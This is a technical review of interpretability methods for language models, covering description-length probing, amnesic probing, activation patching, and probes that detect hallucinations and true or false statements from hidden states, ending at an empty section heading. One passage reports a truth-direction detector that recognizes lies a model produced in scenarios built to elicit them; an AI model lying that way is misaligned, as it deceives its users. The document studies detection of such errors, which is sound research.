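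Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure of how much effort the probe needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, a label to which it gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

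In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. They both train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat this until she has sent all 950,000. The total is lower when the probe needs fewer examples to learn. Sending every label without a probe would take over five million bits.

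| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes and shapes on this layer. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Their second version of the method includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes units the probe does not need. On the first recurrent layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its later layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and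 260.

In the table, the real tags have a shorter code on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second, which supports the older view that part of speech is easier to read from the first. Selectivity favours the second layer largely because random tags are harder to memorize from it. That difficulty reflects how the layer encodes word identity, so it seems a poor reason to rank the second layer higher for part of speech.

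### Removing the directions a probe uses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model depends on what a probe finds, by removing it. They train a linear probe with weights w, and then subtract from every hidden state h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w · h = 4 and w · w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − (4/2) · (1, 1) = (1, −1). After the subtraction, the probe's weighted sum is 0 for every state, so the probe can no longer tell the states apart. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so the training and projection are repeated until the best linear probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

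They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They first left the words visible in the input, and accuracy was 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
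| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the end of a phrase with 83 percent accuracy, well above the 59 percent from guessing, but removing this information did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. Six properties are very few for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can be accurate even when removal has no harmful effect. The probe and the model's output step learn separately, so they may rely on different directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer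 need them at the end.

The damage in the table always increases with the number of directions removed, which is why the last column matters. A BERT state has only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little of it, and removing random directions causes most of the same damage. In a second experiment, with the word to be predicted masked, accuracy started at 57 percent. It fell to 4.7 percent whether grammatical relations or random directions were removed, so that comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses those relations. For coarse part of speech, accuracy was 33.3 percent after the part-of-speech directions were removed and 54.6 percent after random ones were. Removing part of speech mainly hurt predictions of function words. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns.

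Removal can also take out information that was not targeted. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing the directions a probe uses for role may also remove information about position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained the output step. With visible words, accuracy recovered to 97 percent after the removal of coarse part of speech, but only to 74 percent after the removal of grammatical relations, so the projections had removed information that the labels could not replace. Even full recovery does not rule out such a loss, because the retrained output step may have learned to compensate for it.

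The method can also remove too little. It removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so later layers can rebuild a property from what remains. When researchers removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes other removal methods, including LEACE, which computes the erasure directly instead of training a series of probes.

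### Patching as a causal test

Patching avoids deleting anything. For a causal test, researchers copy a state from a prompt that the model completes correctly (the clean run) into an altered version of that prompt (the patched run). The altered prompt without the patch is the corrupted run. To score the patch, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the difference between two logits, the scores that the model assigns to tokens before the softmax. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and

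score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, 1 after someone adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and 3 in the patched run. The score is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67, so the patch reverses two thirds of the drop caused by the noise. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and a negative score means it lowered the difference further.

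The measured effect of a patch depends on the metric. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the patch recovers (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67 percent, of the lost logit difference. If those are the only plausible tokens, the corresponding probabilities of "Paris" are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.95, so the patch recovers (0.95 − 0.73) / (0.98 − 0.73), or 88 percent, of the lost probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. When the corrupted run already gives "Paris" a probability near zero, a harmful patch can hardly lower it further.

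The method of corrupting the prompt matters even more. An influential earlier study added noise to the subject of a factual prompt and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle feedforward layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts and also tried swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

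Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not normally enter. Their evidence comes from testing GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". One attention head normally helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. Noise largely wiped out that behaviour, and the head then appeared to harm the answer in the patching results. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They still recommend swaps, because a swapped prompt is ordinary text.

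### A located fact and a successful edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer that patching identifies as storing a fact is also the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by patching states from a clean run into a run with noise added to the subject. Then they replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small change to one feedforward layer's weights.

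At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the patching effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8 percent. The 94.7 percent figure needs some care, because much of the variation probably comes from the last layer tested. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every other layer.

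Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, so that the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite a noised subject. Patching effects were related to editing success in this version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by its patching effects.

I don't think this refutes the patching results, because patching tests whether a state is enough to restore the right answer, whereas an edit only has to override that answer somewhere in the computation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise the reverse question of how much evidence a successful edit gives about where a behaviour is located. If edits work at almost every layer, as they did in GPT-J, one success is very weak evidence of location.

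### States the model would not produce

Even when a patched state is copied from a real run, it may form a combination with its neighbours that the model never produces by itself, because they were computed for a different prompt. Patching only part of a state can also change the output through a path that the model never normally uses. Suppose two entries are always equal in normal runs, and a later unit responds only to the difference between them, so it stays silent. If a researcher copies in a new value for the first entry alone, the unit switches on and may affect the output.

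*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often move hidden states outside their natural distribution. In some of the networks constructed for the paper, the patch produces the predicted behaviour through a hidden path, so the experiment appears to confirm a false explanation. It is still unknown how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a dispute over a similar problem with patching selected directions. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the problem, while Wu and colleagues considered it less common. The paper also tests methods for detecting harmful cases on examples where the true mechanism is known.

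A practical check is to measure how unusual the patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's normal activations. It then computes the distance of a patched activation a:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags distances above 2. An ordinary activation with 1,000 normally distributed entries has a distance of about √1,000, or 32, so this threshold makes sense only for small components or after rescaling. The library also labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. But a correct explanation also predicts a large effect, so the label justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the patch is harmful.

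### Evidence for decoding, learning and use

High accuracy on held-out data is enough to show that a probe can decode a property from the hidden states. Selectivity and code length also indicate how much the probe had to memorize or learn.

To check what training contributed, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights above them. In a larger part-of-speech experiment, the random weights lowered accuracy on the first recurrent layer only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but they increased the code length from 192 to 294 kilobits. This is decent evidence that training the upper layers made part of speech easier to read. Removal and patching cannot replace this comparison, because they are applied only to the trained model.

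Removing a property from the hidden states and patching states between prompts both help test whether the model uses the property that a probe detects. Removal may also take out other information, and patching can isolate a property only if the two prompts differ in nothing else that matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining interventions to check that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the result holds on new examples. Patching unrelated states should serve as a control.

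By this standard, the evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict masked words is good but incomplete. Removing 240 directions lowered its accuracy by 24 percentage points, while removing as many random ones lowered it by 2. BERT clearly depends on something in those directions, and giving the part-of-speech labels back restored its accuracy. But other information that correlates with part of speech could account for some of the loss.

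## Orgad et al. detect errors from the tokens of the answer

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. An accurate probe could flag unreliable answers without an external source. It would also show that a model's hidden states differ between its right and wrong answers. Orgad and colleagues call every error a hallucination, including factual mistakes, miscalculations and answers based on stereotypes.

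### Free answers from four models

The models were Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b. Each came in a base version, which had only learned to continue text, and an instruct version, which had further training in following instructions. All four answered questions from ten datasets:

- TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies ask for facts from memory. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, and Movies asks who played a given character in a film.
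- Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA come with Wikipedia text that helps with the answer.
- Winobias and Winogrande ask which person or thing a pronoun refers to.
- NLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- Math consists of arithmetic word problems.
- IMDB consists of film reviews, which the model has to classify as positive or negative.

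Many earlier studies forced the model to answer in a single token or showed it examples of short answers. Orgad and colleagues let the models write freely, because people use them that way. The answers were generated with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token.

Orgad et al. counted a response as correct if the known answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions, so they had a language model judge those responses instead. They left out refusals, which are easy to recognize as failures. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position.

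### Finding the exact answer tokens

A probe can be applied to the hidden state at any token of a response. Earlier studies had mostly used the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues proposed using the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing it to "Boston" would make the answer wrong. The word "iconic" is not part of the exact answer, since the answer would still be correct if it were changed to "old".

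In practice, the researchers located the answer in each response without changing tokens to test them. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple rules. For open questions, a program searched the response for the known correct answer. If it found none, Mistral-7b-instruct received the question and the response and had up to five attempts to extract the short answer, which had to appear word for word in the response. The researchers dropped questions for which this failed, so that a probe couldn't learn to treat a missing answer as a sign of error. They also had each of the four models extract answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which worked 95 to 99 percent of the time.

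The extraction method could still bias the results on open questions, where a text search located the correct answers and a language model located the wrong ones. If the language model tended to extract longer phrases, the last exact answer token would differ systematically between right and wrong answers, and a probe could use that difference. This could not explain all of the probes' success, because probes on the last token of the question or the response also detected errors, and those positions do not depend on the extraction.

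### How well the probes detect errors

For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probes already did well at the end of the question. They became less accurate as the model began its response, and were most accurate at the exact answer tokens. Accuracy rose again towards the end of the response, but not to the same level. The probes mostly worked best on middle or later layers. Orgad and colleagues saw this pattern in nearly all of their datasets and models.

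The state at the end of the question cannot contain information from the answer, because the model has not written the answer yet. The researchers think this state reflects the model's general ability to answer that question. A probe can do well in this experiment by recognizing hard questions, because greedy decoding gives only one response per question. If the model instead answered the same question several times with some randomness, every response would share this state, and a probe on it could not tell the right responses from the wrong ones.

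Orgad et al. compared the probes with two simpler kinds of detector. One uses the logits of the tokens the model wrote. The lowest logit is useful because a single token with a low score can make an answer wrong even if the model gave the others high scores. The other shows the model its own answer and asks it to choose between "True" and "False". The table gives AUCs for the two instruct models.

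| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
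| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA, moving the Mistral probe from the last token of the response to the exact answer raises the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. For Llama, the same change adds only 0.02, and the probe beats the best logit score by 0.04. Looking only at the exact answer also helps the logit detector in four of the six columns, so part of the improvement comes from knowing where the answer is, with either detector.

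The probes' advantage is largest on Winobias, where the logits are little better than guessing. One of its sentences is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". Here "she" is the developer, which goes against a stereotype, and language models tend to get such sentences wrong. A probe could learn to detect when the model has chosen the stereotypical profession and the other one is correct. But it could also just learn which sentences go against a stereotype, since the model makes more errors on them. So the high score does not necessarily mean the model had any internal signal that its answer was wrong.

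In the results above, the probe beats all the other methods, as Orgad and colleagues say, but their full results include exceptions. On TriviaQA, the best other method for the base models is to take the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens.

| Model | Lowest probability, exact answer | Probe, last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.74 | 0.85 |
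| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The probe scores about the same on all four models, while the probability score is lower for the instruct versions. This suggests that instruction training made the models' output probabilities a worse guide to correctness without removing the information from their hidden states. The evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the researchers prompted the base and instruct versions differently. Still, the result affects how to read the title *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, because the probe did no better than the output probabilities for the base models on trivia questions.

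### Transfer from one task to another

Orgad and colleagues next trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, for every pair of the ten datasets. They used the layer and token that worked best for the test dataset. Their score for each pair was

max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

An AUC of 0.2 therefore becomes 0.8. A probe with an AUC of 0.2 usually ranks wrong answers above right ones, so its direction still separates them, but in reverse order. This scoring is suitable for testing whether two tasks share a direction, but it overstates how well a practical detector would work. Someone without labelled examples from the new task would not know to reverse the scores, and the unreversed detector would mostly flag correct answers.

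Most pairs scored above 0.5, but this does not by itself show a general signal of truthfulness, because the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens did about as well without any training. When the researchers subtracted the AUC of this baseline, the transferred probes rarely had an advantage. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which test memory for facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which test common sense. Transfer between TriviaQA and Math worked better in one direction than in the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

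Orgad et al. conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one. They also suggest that earlier studies overstated how well probes generalize, because much of the apparent transfer could come from information already visible in the logits.

There is good evidence for the practical warning that a probe trained on trivia should not be trusted to catch errors in sentiment analysis. The evidence for the conclusion about several signals is weaker. Two detectors can have the same AUC and still catch different errors, so a transferred probe that only matches the AUC of the logits may be using other information. A better test would combine the two scores, since the combination should outperform either one alone if they detect different errors.

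A probe can also fail to transfer because of how it is trained. Logistic regression uses whatever separates the training examples, including features that correlate with correctness only in that dataset. A probe may therefore miss a direction that works on every dataset because combining that direction with other features fits the training data better. Research on true and false statements has found a clear case of this.

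### The evidence for a shared truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements were short and uncontroversial, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so that the models were very likely to have learned whether they were true.

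Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which hidden states to study. The target prompt contained two statements labelled true or false, followed by the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request for its label. The source prompt was the same except that it had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. Copying single hidden states from the source run into the target run changed the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" at three places: the city name, the end of the claim and the end of the prompt. They suspected that the states at the end of the claim encode whether the claim is true, because the model has processed the whole claim by then.

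They then plotted those states along the directions in which they varied most. True and false statements formed separate groups, but the direction from false to true was not always the same. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite false-to-true directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, statements about cities and their negations had opposite directions in early layers and the same direction in later ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models represent truth more abstractly as they get larger, and perhaps also as a statement passes through the layers.

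A probe could succeed on such data by detecting probable text, since true statements are often more probable. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model assigned to the text was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had only learned to detect probable text should therefore do badly on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also changed hidden states along the directions their probes had found, and this made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the models use the information the probes detect.

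Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why some probes had nevertheless failed on negated statements. They describe the hidden state at the end of a statement as approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also separates true from false, but it reverses when the statement is negated.

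For a small example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2).

| Statement | Hidden state | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, plain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on plain statements would learn weights proportional to (1, 2), because true and false statements are furthest apart in that direction. It would get every negated statement wrong, even though the first entry alone would classify all four correctly. Its AUC on negated statements would be 0, which Orgad and colleagues' scoring would turn into 1. With a shorter t_P, such as (0, 1), the learned weights would be proportional to (1, 1). The probe would give true and false negated statements the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 under either way of scoring.

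Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions from statements on six topics and their negations. In layer 12 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of the training data, on statements joined with "and" or "or", and on German translations. The resulting detector was trained only on simple factual statements, but it was 94 percent accurate at recognizing lies that the model itself produced in scenarios written to elicit them. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

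### Which findings conflict?

Bürger and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Bürger and colleagues use "universal" mainly for a pattern that appears in different model families, while Orgad and colleagues deny that one signal covers different tasks. Every model family could have a direction for the truth of factual statements that doesn't help with arithmetic or pronouns. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred between datasets of factual questions, which is consistent with this possibility.

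The studies also measure different things. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth or falsity the models should have learned, while Orgad and colleagues needed questions that the models sometimes got wrong. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it, its hidden states may represent the falsehood as true, in which case a direction that reflects what the model learned would miss the error. An error probe could still catch it by detecting the kind of question that the model often gets wrong. Some error probes may mainly detect whether the model recalled a fact at all, which other researchers have since tested.

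The training data probably explains more of the difference than the choice of models, which is unlikely to matter because both Orgad and colleagues and Bürger and colleagues used Llama3-8B and a version of Mistral-7B. A probe trained on one dataset isn't penalized for using features specific to that dataset, whereas Bürger and colleagues trained on several topics and explicitly separated t_G from t_P. Orgad and colleagues suggest training on more varied data and cite Bürger and colleagues as an example.

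Orgad and colleagues suggest that earlier evidence of generalization came largely from information that the logits also provide. The negated statements don't fit this explanation, because a detector based on the text's probability would tend to rank them in the wrong order. The evidence for a shared direction is therefore good for simple statements, but we don't yet know whether the same direction also detects ordinary errors in free answers. One could test this by estimating t_G from statements and applying it to the exact answer tokens in all ten of Orgad and colleagues' datasets.

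### Longer answers and later models

Anyone who wants to use these probes needs access to a model's hidden states, which in practice limits outsiders to open models. Orgad and colleagues also restricted their study to questions with clear correct answers, and left open-ended writing to later research. They recommend training a probe for one specific task, for example in medicine or law, and using its score to warn the user. (They also trained probes to predict the type of error and used one to choose among repeated answers.)

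A biography or a medical explanation has no single exact answer, because it contains many names, dates and citations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses web search to check each of these entities in long responses and labels the tokens of those the model made up. It then trains probes that can flag such tokens while the model is still writing. This is much like looking for exact answer tokens, except that a single response has dozens of them.

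According to the study's abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90 on long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also takes far more computation than a probe, because it samples several responses, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that asking the model directly worked poorly on long text, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68 for the two Llama models tested (8 and 70 billion parameters), although it had done better on short trivia answers.

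Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how complicated such a probe needs to be. They cite *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that have made probing an effective way to detect hallucinations, but note that newer methods have become more elaborate. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and hallucinated responses from existing datasets. Plain logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated alternatives did better.

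Lee and colleagues trace most of the signal to the mean shift, the difference between the average hidden state for hallucinated responses and the average for factual ones. Marks and Tegmark had recommended the same kind of direction for detecting truth. A score based on this direction alone had an AUC of 0.834. The AUC fell to 0.499 when the direction was removed from the hidden states, which Lee and colleagues take to show that the direction is necessary.

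The second result is less informative than it looks. Removing the mean shift makes the two averages identical, and logistic regression trained on two groups with identical averages gives every example the same score. The AUC would therefore fall to about 0.5 for any property that a linear probe can detect. The other directions can still help a probe. Suppose the first entry of a state is the label (1 or −1) plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise. The averages differ only in the first entry, but subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the label exactly. This may be why the full probe does so much better than the mean shift alone.

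Lee and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing the model's states towards the hallucinated side made its answers to multiple-choice questions less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful. Across 25 models, they also found that detection improved with size, from an AUC of 0.86–0.91 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for one with 70 billion. They have not tested whether this simple signal persists in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

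Lee and colleagues' results support Orgad and colleagues' finding that error detectors transfer poorly between datasets. The mean shifts for different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the shifts may have a small part in common, but a detector built for one dataset would work poorly on another. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions.

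The 0.952 also shouldn't be compared with the AUCs that Orgad and colleagues report, because it comes from responses that the models only read. In a small test with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues took the mean shift from responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had read and applied it to responses that the model had written. A probe had an AUC of 0.943 on the responses the model had read, but the transferred direction had an AUC of 0.477 on those it had written, slightly worse than guessing. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had found a similar problem in tasks where a model must stick to a given source, which they describe in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* Their probes worked well on data like their training data but poorly on other tasks. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into a text also did poorly on errors that models had made themselves. A probe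 meant to catch a model's own errors should therefore be trained and tested on responses from that model.

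## Orgad et al. and Gekhman et al. look for correct answers a model does not give

A model that answers a question wrongly may give the right answer on another try. Orgad and colleagues used this to sort errors on TriviaQA. For each question they sampled 30 responses at temperature 1, so the model drew each token at random according to its own probabilities. They chose 30 because sampling more responses no longer raised the share of questions with at least one correct response.

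They then trained probes to recognize each type of question from the hidden states of the greedy response.

| Type | Pattern in the 30 responses | Probe AUC, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
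| Two competing answers | A correct and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, with counts no more than 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The types cover 96 percent of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors, and a question can belong to more than one type. "Consistently correct" counts as an error type because the model still sometimes gets some of these questions wrong. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it answered "Q", which is correct, 15 times and "X" 15 times.

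The probes did worst when the model repeated a wrong answer or alternated between two competing answers. This limits their practical use, because asking again won't expose an error that the model repeats nearly every time. The probes did well when the model gave many different answers, but the output probabilities might also identify these cases, since a model that gives more than ten answers spreads its probability widely. Orgad and colleagues do not compare the type probes with a score based on the logits.

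### Choosing one of thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues next used their error probe, which reads the last exact answer token, to choose among the 30 responses. They kept the response with the highest estimated probability of being correct. They compared this method with greedy decoding, picking at random from the 30, and picking the most frequent answer.

Suppose the 30 responses contain one wrong answer 18 times, the correct answer 4 times and other wrong answers 8 times. A majority vote fails, and a random pick succeeds with a probability of 4/30, or 13 percent. The probe succeeds if it ranks one of the four correct responses above all 26 wrong ones. In a similar real case, Mistral-7b-instruct was asked to name the novel that *Men Against the Sea* and *Pitcairn's Island* follow. It answered "Robinson Crusoe" 18 times and "Mutiny on the Bounty", the correct answer, only twice, but the probe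 chose the correct one.

Because all 30 responses answer the same question, the probe cannot succeed here just by recognizing hard questions.

The table gives the accuracy of each method for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, correct at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
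| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points for some error types. In the table, the probe beats greedy decoding by 33 to 46 points in the last three rows, but by only one point where the model is mostly right. They attribute one of the large gains to questions with many answers and no correct one, which must be a slip, since no method can pick a correct answer from a set that has none. They call the method a diagnostic tool and do not propose it as a way to fix errors. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still generate a wrong one.

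The large gains depend partly on how the questions are grouped. The third row contains questions the model usually gets wrong, so greedy decoding is bound to do badly there and the majority vote must score zero. Almost any other rule would look better. Even a random pick beats greedy decoding, and always choosing the rarest answer would have found "Blaenavon". The probe's 53 percent is still far above the 15 percent for a random pick, so it does seem to detect something about the answers.

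The first row avoids this problem because it includes every question, and there the probe beats the majority vote by 4 points. For the base version of Mistral, the probe scored 62 percent, slightly below greedy decoding at 63 and the majority vote at 65. The overall gains were larger on some other tasks. On the arithmetic problems, base Mistral was right 25 percent of the time with greedy decoding, 49 percent with a majority vote and 60 percent with the probe.

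### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a formal definition. (Five of the authors had also worked on the study by Orgad and colleagues.) They point out that a probe that classifies single answers may only detect uncertainty, and that a model can recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one. They therefore measure how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to one question:

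K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

K resembles an AUC computed separately for each question, so a scoring method does not score higher for separating easy questions from hard ones. The full definition averages K over all phrasings of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing to save computation.

An external scorer may use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. An internal scorer may also use the hidden states, and they used a linear probe for this. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal scorer's average K is higher than every external scorer's by a statistically significant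 margin.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores come from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
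| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight correct-wrong pairs, and the probe orders all of them correctly, so K is perfect. But K does not measure confidence. The probe scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group", and it gives every answer, including the two correct ones, less than a 50 percent chance of being right.

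### The gap between internal and external scores

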